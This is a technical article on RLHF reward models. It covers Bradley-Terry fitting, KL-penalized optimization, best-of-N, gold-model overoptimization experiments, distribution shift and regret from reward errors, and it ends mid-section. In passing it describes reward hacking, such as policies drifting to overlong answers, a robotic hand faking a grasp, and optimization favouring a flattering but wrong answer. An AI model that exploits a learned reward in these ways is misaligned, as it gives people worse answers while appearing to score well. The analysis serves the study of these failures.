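# Training Reward Models on Policy Samples: Reward-Weighted Sampling and Distribution Shift in RLHF

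## How a reward model is trained and then optimized

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can put into a formula, such as tone or helpfulness. It became widely known through ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as now part of post-training, the group of stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

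Developers first use the human judgments to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Suppose that in the pairs people judged, the longer answer was usually better because it left less out. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Optimization then pushes the language model towards answers longer than any in the training pairs, and the score keeps rising even though the extra words no longer help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this example and reports that optimized models in other experiments wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. The reward model in this case is accurate on ordinary answers but fails on answers that optimization selected for their high scores.

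### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers. A policy, π, is a language model treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt x. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. Developers sample pairs of answers, show each pair to an evaluator and record the preferred one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. Their summaries came from the current policy, the initial policy, the people who wrote the posts, and various baselines. Developers therefore choose where the pairs come from, and μ denotes the resulting sampling distribution. If they collect comparisons only once, before optimizing the policy, the dataset is fixed.

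Evaluators disagree. In the summarization project the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The usual model of such judgments, the Bradley-Terry model, therefore gives probabilities. It assumes that every answer has a true reward r*, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

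A difference of zero gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that evaluators prefer a, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. They fit it by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the choices evaluators actually made:

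L_μ(r) = −E_(x, pairs from μ) [ log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer)) ]

The learned reward, r̂, is the function that minimizes this loss on the collected data. Stiennon and colleagues write the loss as an average over a dataset D. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) label the loss with the policy that generated the pairs, which shows that μ sets how much each error counts in the fit. In their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) work out the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of features, r(x,y) = η·φ(x,y). Fitting the reward model is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

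The loss contains only differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding any quantity c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore not evidence that the first answer is better. Developers have to choose a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, while Gao and colleagues shifted them so that the initial policy's answers did.

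### The penalized objective and its solution

With r̂ in hand, developers look for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_(y from π) [ r̂(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term contains the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on.

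This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Take one prompt and write the objective as a single sum over answers:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) [ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r̂(x,y)/β ]

Since r̂/β is the logarithm of exp(r̂/β), it can move inside the first logarithm, and the bracket becomes

log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β)) )

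The denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Let Z(x) be its sum, and let q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Substituting q gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals q. The optimal policy is therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β)

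This reward-tilted distribution is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its score over β, then normalized. The unknown constant c(x) scales every term for a prompt by the same factor, so it cancels and doesn't affect the optimal policy. A smaller β tilts the distribution more strongly toward high-scoring answers. If π_ref produces two answers equally often and one scores one unit higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer 7.4 times as often as the other at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

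The formula can also be solved for the reward, which gives r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is another per-prompt constant, so it cancels in every comparison. Any policy therefore defines a reward, r = β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, a method they called direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy serves as its own reward model, but it still learns from pairs drawn from some μ.

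### Reward-weighted sampling

Reward-weighted sampling means drawing answers with a probability that rises with their learned reward. The exact tilt is the ideal version, and nobody can compute it for real text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. A large pool of samples gives an approximation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, drew 8,192 answers per test prompt from the reference policy and weighted each one by the exponential of its score, divided by the pool's total. They could then read off the tilted policy's average reward and its KL divergence without training anything. (Their β is an inverse temperature, the reciprocal of the β above.)

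Best-of-N selection is cruder and far more common: draw N answers from π_ref, score them and keep the top one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution that results. Let F(y) be the probability that a random answer from π_ref scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, so, if no two answers tie, the procedure returns y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. Where each single answer is very improbable, as with long texts, this is close to

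N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y|x)

which is again a tilt of the reference policy. The quantity in the exponent is log F(y), the logarithm of the answer's percentile rank, and 1/(N−1) plays the part of β. Best-of-N therefore responds only to the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gaps between them. With N = 16, the highest-ranked answers become up to 16 times as likely as under π_ref, and an answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

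Many papers state the KL divergence of best-of-N as exactly log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which gives about 1.84 nats for N = 16, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. The error is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most likely answer, so the formula is nearly exact for long answers but can be badly off for yes-or-no questions.

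The policy deployed in a product is the one trained with RL, usually by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO samples answers from the current policy, scores each with r̂ minus the KL penalty, and raises the probability of those that scored well. The tilt is the optimum of the objective that PPO maximizes, but a finite network trained for a finite number of steps moves only part of the way to that optimum.

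Most of the literature calls drawing comparisons from such a policy "on-policy" or "policy-induced" sampling. Reward-weighted sampling supplies answers that evaluators can compare and a reward model can learn from. It differs from reward-weighted regression, which trains a policy by imitating actions in proportion to their reward. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on reward-weighted regression among the earlier work behind the tilt formula.

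Three terms for how data reach the training run overlap and are easy to confuse. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the current policy. "Online" refers to timing, but papers use it differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses it for RLHF with fresh human feedback at intervals, whereas Stiennon and colleagues, who alternated between large batches of labels and retraining, called their own procedure "offline". *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) counts standard RLHF as online because PPO samples from the policy throughout, so a run can be online in this sense even if its human comparisons stay fixed. "Iterated" means that sampling, labeling, refitting and optimizing are repeated in rounds. Iterated data need not be purely on-policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*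 (2026) notes that methods which collect a batch after each model update are strictly only partly online, and may mix answers from the current policy with answers from elsewhere.

### Gold reward models and overoptimization

To find out whether optimization has gone too far, a researcher needs to know the true reward of the optimized answers, which takes many human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, by best-of-N and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold score is defined as the true reward in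 this setup, they could measure the true reward at every stage.

The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. This is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − γd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − γ log d)

The coefficients α and γ (the paper writes β for the second) differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. On the best-of-N curve, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at d = α/γ, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form from data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it by running the experiment up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The gold reward declined more slowly with larger reward models. Training on more comparisons also helped, although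 reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same rise or fall in gold reward, so KL divergence is of little use for comparing the two methods.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not change the gold reward reached at a given distance from the initial policy, and its effect resembled early stopping. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other RL runs, but cautioned that the finding might depend on their training settings.

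If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it would raise the true reward less than the learned reward, but the true reward would keep rising. Because the gold reward falls instead, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers moving outside the range the reward model was trained on, as in the case of length. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not isolate it. They varied model size, the amount of data and the penalty, but not the source of the compared answers.

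Other researchers have reproduced the result. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up with openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human evaluators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time, and overoptimization appeared again. With a single reward model trained on these noisy labels, a KL penalty of 0.2 was enough to prevent overoptimization but considerably reduced final performance, which fits the comparison with early stopping. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues applied the method to current models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. When they drew the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always favoring the higher score, 33.6%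 of the labels changed.

A gold model is still a reward model, so its scores may resemble those of the smaller models more closely than human judgments would. Gao and colleagues give this as one reason their results might not transfer. Their method also leaves out labeling errors, since it counts whatever the gold model prefers as right. Human evaluators can prefer the wrong thing. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

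## How the sampling distribution changes the fitted reward model

Developers can respond to overoptimization by collecting more comparisons, which reduces the errors caused by small samples. With unlimited comparisons from a sampling distribution μ, the learned reward would be the exact minimizer of the loss L_μ, but that minimizer could still depend on μ. The choice of μ hardly matters if some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the evaluators' preferences exactly. Otherwise, the fit has to accept errors on some answers to avoid errors on others, and μ determines which answers count for more.

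### Three changes called distribution shift

The term "distribution shift" can refer to three different changes in RLHF. Most often it means that the reward model learns from the reference policy's answers but then scores the optimized policy's answers. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given its input does not. Ackermann and colleagues rely on these unchanged label probabilities to calculate how much more likely a labeled pair is under the new policy than under the old one. The probability that an evaluator prefers one answer to the other appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves only the ratio of the two policies' probabilities.

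The training answers can also change when developers collect comparisons in rounds, because the reward model from one round shapes the policy that supplies answers for the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that the optimized policy can change the distribution of future comparisons. A fixed dataset has no such feedback, but a reward model trained on it is still fully exposed to covariate shift.

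Finally, the labeling rule can change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure. Rewriting the instructions or hiring different evaluators may change the true reward r*. Sampling new answers from the current policy does not correct the old labels. Reweighting the old pairs does not correct them either, because the preference probabilities no longer cancel in the weights. The results below all assume a constant labeling rule.

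### When the reward model can represent the preferences

Take one pair of answers. Let p be the actual probability that evaluators prefer the first, and q the probability that the reward model predicts. The expected loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the evaluators are and does not depend on q. The KL term is zero only when q = p. If some parameter setting gives q = p on every pair, it minimizes the loss on each pair, so it also minimizes the average loss, whatever weights μ assigns to the pairs.

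For this minimizer to be unique, μ has to cover all the answers to a prompt and connect them, either by pairing them directly or through a chain of pairs. Each pair fixes the difference between two rewards, and differences add up along a chain, so connecting all the answers fixes every reward up to the usual per-prompt constant. If evaluators only compare short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, developers could add 5 points to the reward of every long answer without changing the loss. Drawing both answers independently from a single policy avoids this problem, because any two answers the policy can produce can be paired. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, language models also give every possible answer some positive probability, so the reference policy formally covers everything. However, an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not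 appear in a finite dataset.

In the linear reward model, the answers sampled from μ need to differ in their features. Liu, Shi and Sun note that comparisons identify only the directions of the parameter vector that affect reward differences. If the two answers in every pair have the same tone, the data cannot determine the weight on tone.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a more general version of this result. For a large class of well-specified problems, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training distribution alone finds the best predictor for the target distribution. The excess error falls in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions. Fisher information measures how much information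 a typical example gives about each parameter. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for every algorithm. The trace is large, and more examples are needed, when predictions on the target depend on parameters about which the training examples give little information. In this well-specified case, drawing comparisons from the optimized policy could reduce the number of labels needed, but with enough data both sources would lead to the same reward.

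### A straight line fitted to a curved reward

A small example shows what changes when the reward model is too simple. Let t measure one feature of an answer, such as its amount of detail, on a scale where the reference policy's answers average 0. Suppose the true reward is

r*(t) = t − t²/4

It rises to a peak of 1 at t = 2 and then falls, returning to 0 at t = 4. The reward model can only be a straight line, r̂(t) = a + bt, and the sampled answers follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. To keep the algebra short, fit the line by least squares to the true rewards themselves instead of to comparisons. The slope is then

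b = Cov(t, r*(t)) / Var(t) = 1 − Cov(t, t²)/4 = 1 − m/2

because Cov(t, t²) = 2m for this distribution. The slope equals the derivative of the true reward at t = m, so the line follows the curve's direction wherever the samples are concentrated.

| Mean of sampled answers, m | Fitted slope | Effect on the feature | Pairs that the line fitted at m = 0 ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | rewarded | 99.8% |
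| 2 | 0 | ignored | 50% |
| 3 | −1/2 | penalized | 7.9% |

The last column follows from factoring the difference between two true rewards:

r*(t₁) − r*(t₂) = (t₁ − t₂)(1 − (t₁ + t₂)/4)

Of two answers, the one with more of the feature is better only if their feature values sum to less than 4. This is almost always true for pairs from the reference policy, but rarely true for pairs from a distribution centered on 3. The old line favors the answer with more of the feature, so it picks the better answer in far fewer than half of the pairs centered on 3.

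A test on held-out answers from the reference policy would not show that the line fits poorly elsewhere, since it accounts for 89% of the variance in true reward on those answers. But optimization easily moves the policy away from the reference distribution. Tilting that distribution by exp(t/β) shifts its mean to 1/β and leaves its variance unchanged. With β = 1/3, the optimized policy is centered on 3, where a line fitted to fresh samples would penalize the feature that the old line rewards. With β = 1/4, the policy is centered on 4, and the average learned reward has risen by 4 units while the average true reward has returned to its value under the reference policy.

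More data from the reference policy would only make the estimated slope of 1 more precise. Adding a t² term to the reward model would solve the problem, because least squares would then recover the true curve from samples at any m. Replacing the least-squares shortcut with a logistic fit to Bradley-Terry comparisons gives different slopes, but they have the same signs and are also zero at m = 2, so the main conclusion still holds.

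### Preferences that no single score reproduces

In the straight-line example, a true reward exists, and a larger model could represent it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) considers preferences for which no true reward exists. Its reward model can assign any score to any answer, so capacity is not a constraint. Both answers in each training pair are independent draws from a policy π. P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers y to y′.

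Their proof starts with win rates. Let P(z ≻ π) be the probability that answer z beats a random answer from π, and let P̂(z ≻ π) be the same quantity according to the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the score of z is proportional to

π(z) [ P(z ≻ π) − P̂(z ≻ π) ]

At the optimum this is zero, so the fitted model reproduces every answer's average win rate against π, but not necessarily the result of each individual pair.

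Now suppose that the fitted model gets one pair wrong, y against y′. Construct a new policy π′ that draws from π half the time and returns y′ the other half. The win rate of y against π′ is

P(y ≻ π′) = ½ P(y ≻ π) + ½ P(y ≻ y′)

The fitted model gets the first term right and the second wrong, so it gets the win rate of y against π′ wrong. A model fitted to pairs from π′ would have to get that win rate right, so the two fitted rewards differ, even though π and π′ can produce exactly the same answers. The proof establishes that the gap between y and at least one other answer changes, which is enough to show that the fit depends on π. It does not establish that the gap between y and y′ itself changes, which is the slightly stronger claim in the theorem as stated.

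*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof from one half to any share between 0 and 1. Even a slight shift of the sampler towards the misjudged answer therefore moves the fitted reward.

They also give a table of preferences among three answers that no set of scores can match. Evaluators prefer y₂ to y₁ 90% of the time and y₃ to y₁ two thirds of the time, but they are evenly split between y₂ and y₃. The tie requires equal scores for y₂ and y₃, but the comparisons with y₁ require y₂ to score log 9 ≈ 2.20 above y₁ and y₃ only log 2 ≈ 0.69 above it. Fitting scores to these preferences under three samplers gives the following results:

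| Sampler's shares of y₁, y₂ and y₃ | Fitted gap between y₂ and y₃ | Predicted chance that y₂ beats y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.06 | 74% |
| one third each | 0.35 | 59% |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.10 | 52% |

If optimization makes y₁ rare, the comparison between y₂ and y₃ matters most, and the reward model predicts it worst when trained on samples that are mostly y₁. Training on comparisons drawn from the optimized policy brings the prediction close to the actual 50%, but makes the errors on comparisons with y₁ larger.

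Cyclic preferences are a more extreme case. If evaluators usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can match them, because A would have to score higher than itself. Whether individual people have such preferences is an old question. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites work by the psychologist Amos Tversky from 1969 on intransitive judgments. But cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three evaluators rank three answers as follows:

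- y₃, y₁, y₂
- y₂, y₃, y₁
- y₁, y₂, y₃

Two of the three annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. If the sampler mostly returns y₁, the fitted reward model scores y₃ highest. If it mostly returns y₂, the model scores y₁ highest, and if it mostly returns y₃, the model scores y₂ highest. If it returns all three equally often, they receive the same score.

A single set of rewards may not fit mixed preferences, even when nobody disagrees about the order. Suppose half of the evaluators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for answers a, b and c, and the other half are indifferent. Averaged over both groups, a beats b 69% of the time, and b beats c equally often. Rewards that match those two figures predict that a beats c 83% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%. Collecting more comparisons does not let developers separate the groups either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*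 (2026), a survey, reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the mix of evaluator types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

In such cases, the win-rate property implies that the scores rank answers by how often they beat a random answer from π, because an answer's win rate under the fitted model rises with its score. This resembles a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters place them above the others, except that π determines how much each opponent counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that reward learning from mixed labelers can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing different people's interests that nobody chose explicitly. Changing the sampler changes this rule because it changes how much each opponent counts.

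In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Yang (2025) studied how much average utility alignment methods can lose when each user has their own Bradley-Terry rewards. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the learned policy. For RLHF with a KL constraint, distortion can grow exponentially with the steepness of the users' preference curves, or even without limit, depending on how developers sample the comparison pairs. For Nash learning, it is about half the steepness, whatever the distribution of pairs. These worst-case results don't estimate the loss in an ordinary product.

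Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers as input and predicts which one evaluators prefer. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats. With unlimited data and capacity, the preference model converges to P(y ≻ y′) for every pair that the sampler covers, so the sampler does not affect the limit. The theorem's dependence on the sampler therefore comes from reducing each answer's quality to one number. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence may remain with an approximate model or finite data.

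### The argument that standard RLHF is inconsistent

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the right value as the data grow. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the usual reward model is inconsistent after the first policy update. The argument has three premises:

1. At each update, the policy gradient averages over answers from the current policy and uses the learned reward to decide which of them to make more likely. The reward model therefore needs to be accurate on current answers.
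2. The reward model minimizes its loss on pairs from the initial policy. With unlimited data, its parameters converge to the best setting for those old pairs, θ°.
3. The true reward lies outside the model class, so no parameter setting is right everywhere. The best setting for pairs from the current policy, θ*, generally differs from θ°.

The estimate therefore converges to θ° rather than the θ* that the update requires, and the policy gradient is generally wrong as well. Collecting more old comparisons does not fix this.

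The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The paper shows that the loss of θ° on current pairs is at least as large as the loss of θ*, and states that the two are typically equal only at the first training step. The inequality follows from the definition of θ* as the minimizer, so it would hold even for a perfectly specified reward model, but the two losses would then be equal at every step. The inequality is strict only if the reward model is misspecified, which the paper assumes without testing in its language models. In its small two-dimensional illustration, the model is misspecified by construction, because a network with four hidden units has to fit a surface with many peaks.

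The paper also derives an upper bound on the harm from using the old fit and argues that this bound stays positive even with unlimited data. A positive upper bound does not show that the harm is positive, so the bound adds little to the argument from misspecification.

The paper infers that a policy optimized against θ° earns no more reward than one optimized against θ*, but it measures both by the reward model with parameters θ*, not by the true reward. This makes its conclusion about the final policy weaker than it may appear, because the parameters that best predict preferences between current answers may not lead to the best policy. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that removing the inconsistency does not guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

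### Are large reward models nearly well specified?

The sampling distribution may matter little in practice if the misspecification is tiny, because θ° and θ* may then give almost the same predictions. Modern reward models have billions of parameters and can represent far more than straight lines. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward declined more slowly with larger reward models. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry form as a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

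This reply is strong where the reward model is too small. It doesn't help where no true reward exists, because the theorem of Munos and colleagues holds even with unlimited capacity. Human evaluators want different things, so some misspecification of this kind is almost certain, though it is hard to say how much. Disagreement between evaluators is not enough to show misspecification, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts disagreement when two rewards are close. Ties are not enough either. Nath and colleagues found equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI-assisted annotation, but equal rewards would explain those ties equally well.

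Gold-model experiments often add another formal misspecification through their labels. Gao et al. and Ackermann et al. both always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. A Bradley-Terry model can't fit such labels perfectly, because any finite reward gap gives a preference probability below 1. But a flexible model can order every pair correctly and keep improving its fit by widening the gaps between its scores, so this misfit need not cause wrong rankings.

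A reward model that is nearly well specified on old answers may still fit new ones poorly. The part of the loss that comes from wrong predictions is an average of nonnegative KL terms, so if no pair is more than W times as likely under the current policy as under the old one, the average error on current pairs can be up to W times the average on old pairs. Best-of-16 selection can make each answer up to 16 times as likely, and therefore a pair up to 256 times as likely. An error of 0.001 nats on the reference policy's pairs could then become 0.256 nats, about the error from predicting even odds when evaluators prefer one answer 84% of the time. This is an upper bound, and the actual increase may be much smaller.

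A large reward model trained on limited data can fail on new answers because the data do not determine their scores, even if it would learn them with more data. Overoptimization in practice is therefore not direct evidence for the inconsistency argument either. The right remedy depends on whether the cause is a shortage of data or misspecification. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, reweighting the training examples towards the target distribution is the best possible method under certain worst-case forms of misspecification, but it needs more data than ordinary fitting when the model is well specified. Developers could identify the cause by fitting the same reward model to larger and larger datasets from two different samplers. If the two sets of predictions converge, the problem was a shortage of data, but if they settle on different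 values, the model is misspecified in a way that makes its predictions depend on the sampler.

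## Which reward errors change the optimized policy

Shortages of data and misspecification both leave errors in the reward model, but some errors do far more harm than others. If the reward model overrates a bad answer that the policy rarely gives, optimization can make that answer the policy's usual output. If it misjudges an answer that neither the optimized policy nor the best possible policy would give, the error has no effect. For the KL-penalized objective, an exact formula gives how much any set of errors lowers the objective.

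### The exact cost of an error

Write Δ = r̂ − r* for the error on each answer, and π_r for the reference policy tilted by exp(r/β). Optimizing the learned reward leads to π_r̂, while the best policy is π_r*. The earlier derivation, with the true reward in place of the learned one, gives the true objective of any policy π:

J*(π) = β log Z* − β KL(π ‖ π_r*)

A policy's regret is how far its value falls below the maximum, β log Z*, so the regret of π_r̂ is β KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r*). Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* that the best policy has this form even if the reward model cannot represent the true reward.

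Both policies tilt the same reference policy, so their ratio contains only the error:

π_r̂(y|x) / π_r*(y|x) = exp(Δ(x,y)/β) / E_(π_r*)[exp(Δ/β)]

Taking the logarithm, averaging over answers from π_r̂ and multiplying by β gives

regret = E_(π_r̂)[Δ] − β log E_(π_r*)[exp(Δ/β)]

For small errors, the logarithmic term is approximately E_(π_r*)[Δ] + Var(Δ)/(2β), with the variance taken under π_r*. Tilting π_r* by the error also raises the average error by about Var(Δ)/β. Subtracting leaves

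regret ≈ Var_(π_r*)(Δ) / (2β)

A reward error that is the same for every answer to a prompt has no variance, so it causes no regret. Regret comes from differences between the errors on different answers. Each answer is weighted by its probability after tilting, which may be far from its probability in the training data.

Large errors need a more careful version. Suppose the error is added gradually, and let π_t be the policy tilted by r* + tΔ, with t running from 0 to 1. Then

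regret = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t Var_(π_t)(Δ) dt

The variance is now measured under each policy along the path from the best one to the one developers actually get. If no answer's error is larger than ε, the variance never exceeds ε² and the regret is at most ε²/(2β). Hong and colleagues similarly define misspecification by the largest error that the best available reward model makes on any prompt and answer. Nobody can check every possible text for the largest error, so in practice developers measure averages.

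### Two errors of the same size

In this example, one prompt has four possible answers and β = 0.5. Answer A is ordinary (true reward 0), B is good (1), C is excellent (3), and D is flattering but wrong (−2). The reference policy gives A 60% of the time, B 38%, and C and D 1% each.

One faulty reward model scores D at 4, another scores C at −3, and each scores every other answer correctly. Each is wrong by 6 points on an answer with a reference probability of 1%, so both have a mean squared error of 0.01 × 36 = 0.36 under the reference policy.

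| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 38% | 1% | 1% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Optimized for the true reward | 8% | 38% | 54% | 0.002% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Optimized with D scored at 4 | 2% | 8% | 11% | 80% | −1.20 | 4.00 |
| Optimized with C scored at −3 | 18% | 82% | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Overrating D does about ten times as much harm as underrating C. The policy that avoids C is still better than the reference, because B is a reasonable substitute, but the policy that prefers D is far worse than the reference.

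Underrating C and overrating D also have different maximum losses. Underrating C can at most remove it from the output, and the other answers in the optimal policy then become more likely to fill the gap. The resulting loss is β log(1/(1 − 0.54)), or 0.39, and the score of −3 already comes very close to that limit. Overrating D can cause a loss of up to β log(1/π_r*(D)), about 5.3, and this limit rises as the overrated answer becomes worse or rarer. Underrating can still cause a large loss if it affects most of what the best policy would say. If excellent answers made up 99% of the optimal output, removing them all would cause a loss of about 2.3.

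The variance approximation fails badly here, because errors of 6 points are not small at β = 0.5. It predicts a regret of 0.0009 for overrating D, which the optimal policy almost never produces, and 8.9 for underrating C. The integral gives the correct values because it includes policies that often produce D and others that rarely produce C.

Measuring reward error on the optimized policy's own answers can still miss errors that cause regret. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a lemma that bounds regret by the mean squared error under the learned policy, divided by β. The lemma requires that the estimated reward is never below the true reward, and the algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain answers to meet this condition. When D is overrated, the condition holds, and the bound of 58 is valid but loose. When C is underrated, the condition fails,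 and the same expression gives 0.0005 although the actual regret is 0.39. The optimized policy almost never produces C, so the error on C adds little to the mean squared error.

### Low average error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that, for a given data distribution, a low enough expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model can stay within that level and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

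Making D rarer can reduce the average error while increasing the regret. If D's reference probability falls to one in a million, with the difference going to A, a score of 7.9 is enough for D to make up half of the optimized policy's output. The mean squared error under the reference policy falls by a factor of about 3,700, to 0.0001, but the regret rises to 4.6. This happens because the score required grows only with the logarithm of D's rarity, while D's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability.

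The earlier limit on how far the average error can grow used the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses an average ratio instead, in a bound on the regret of methods that reweight a reference policy's answers. The bound includes the root-mean-square error under the reference policy multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where 1 + χ² is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers from the new policy π. In the original example with D overrated, that average is 65, so a root-mean-square error of 0.6 limits the average error on the new policy's answers to 4.85. The actual average error is 4.80. With C underrated, the limit is 0.81, but the actual average error is nearly zero.

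### Is it enough to rank the best answers correctly?

If errors count by their probability after tilting, accuracy on highly scored answers should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turn this into a theorem. They measure an answer's quality by its percentile among the reference policy's answers, and assume that the reward model's scores are also percentiles, possibly assigned to the wrong answers. Let g(u) be the true percentile of the answer that the reward model places at percentile u. The optimized policy's win rate, its chance of beating a random reference answer, is then

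∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

The KL divergence from the reference depends only on β, so we can compare different ranking mistakes at the same divergence. The factor e^(u/β) is largest at the top of the learned ranking and becomes more concentrated there as β falls.

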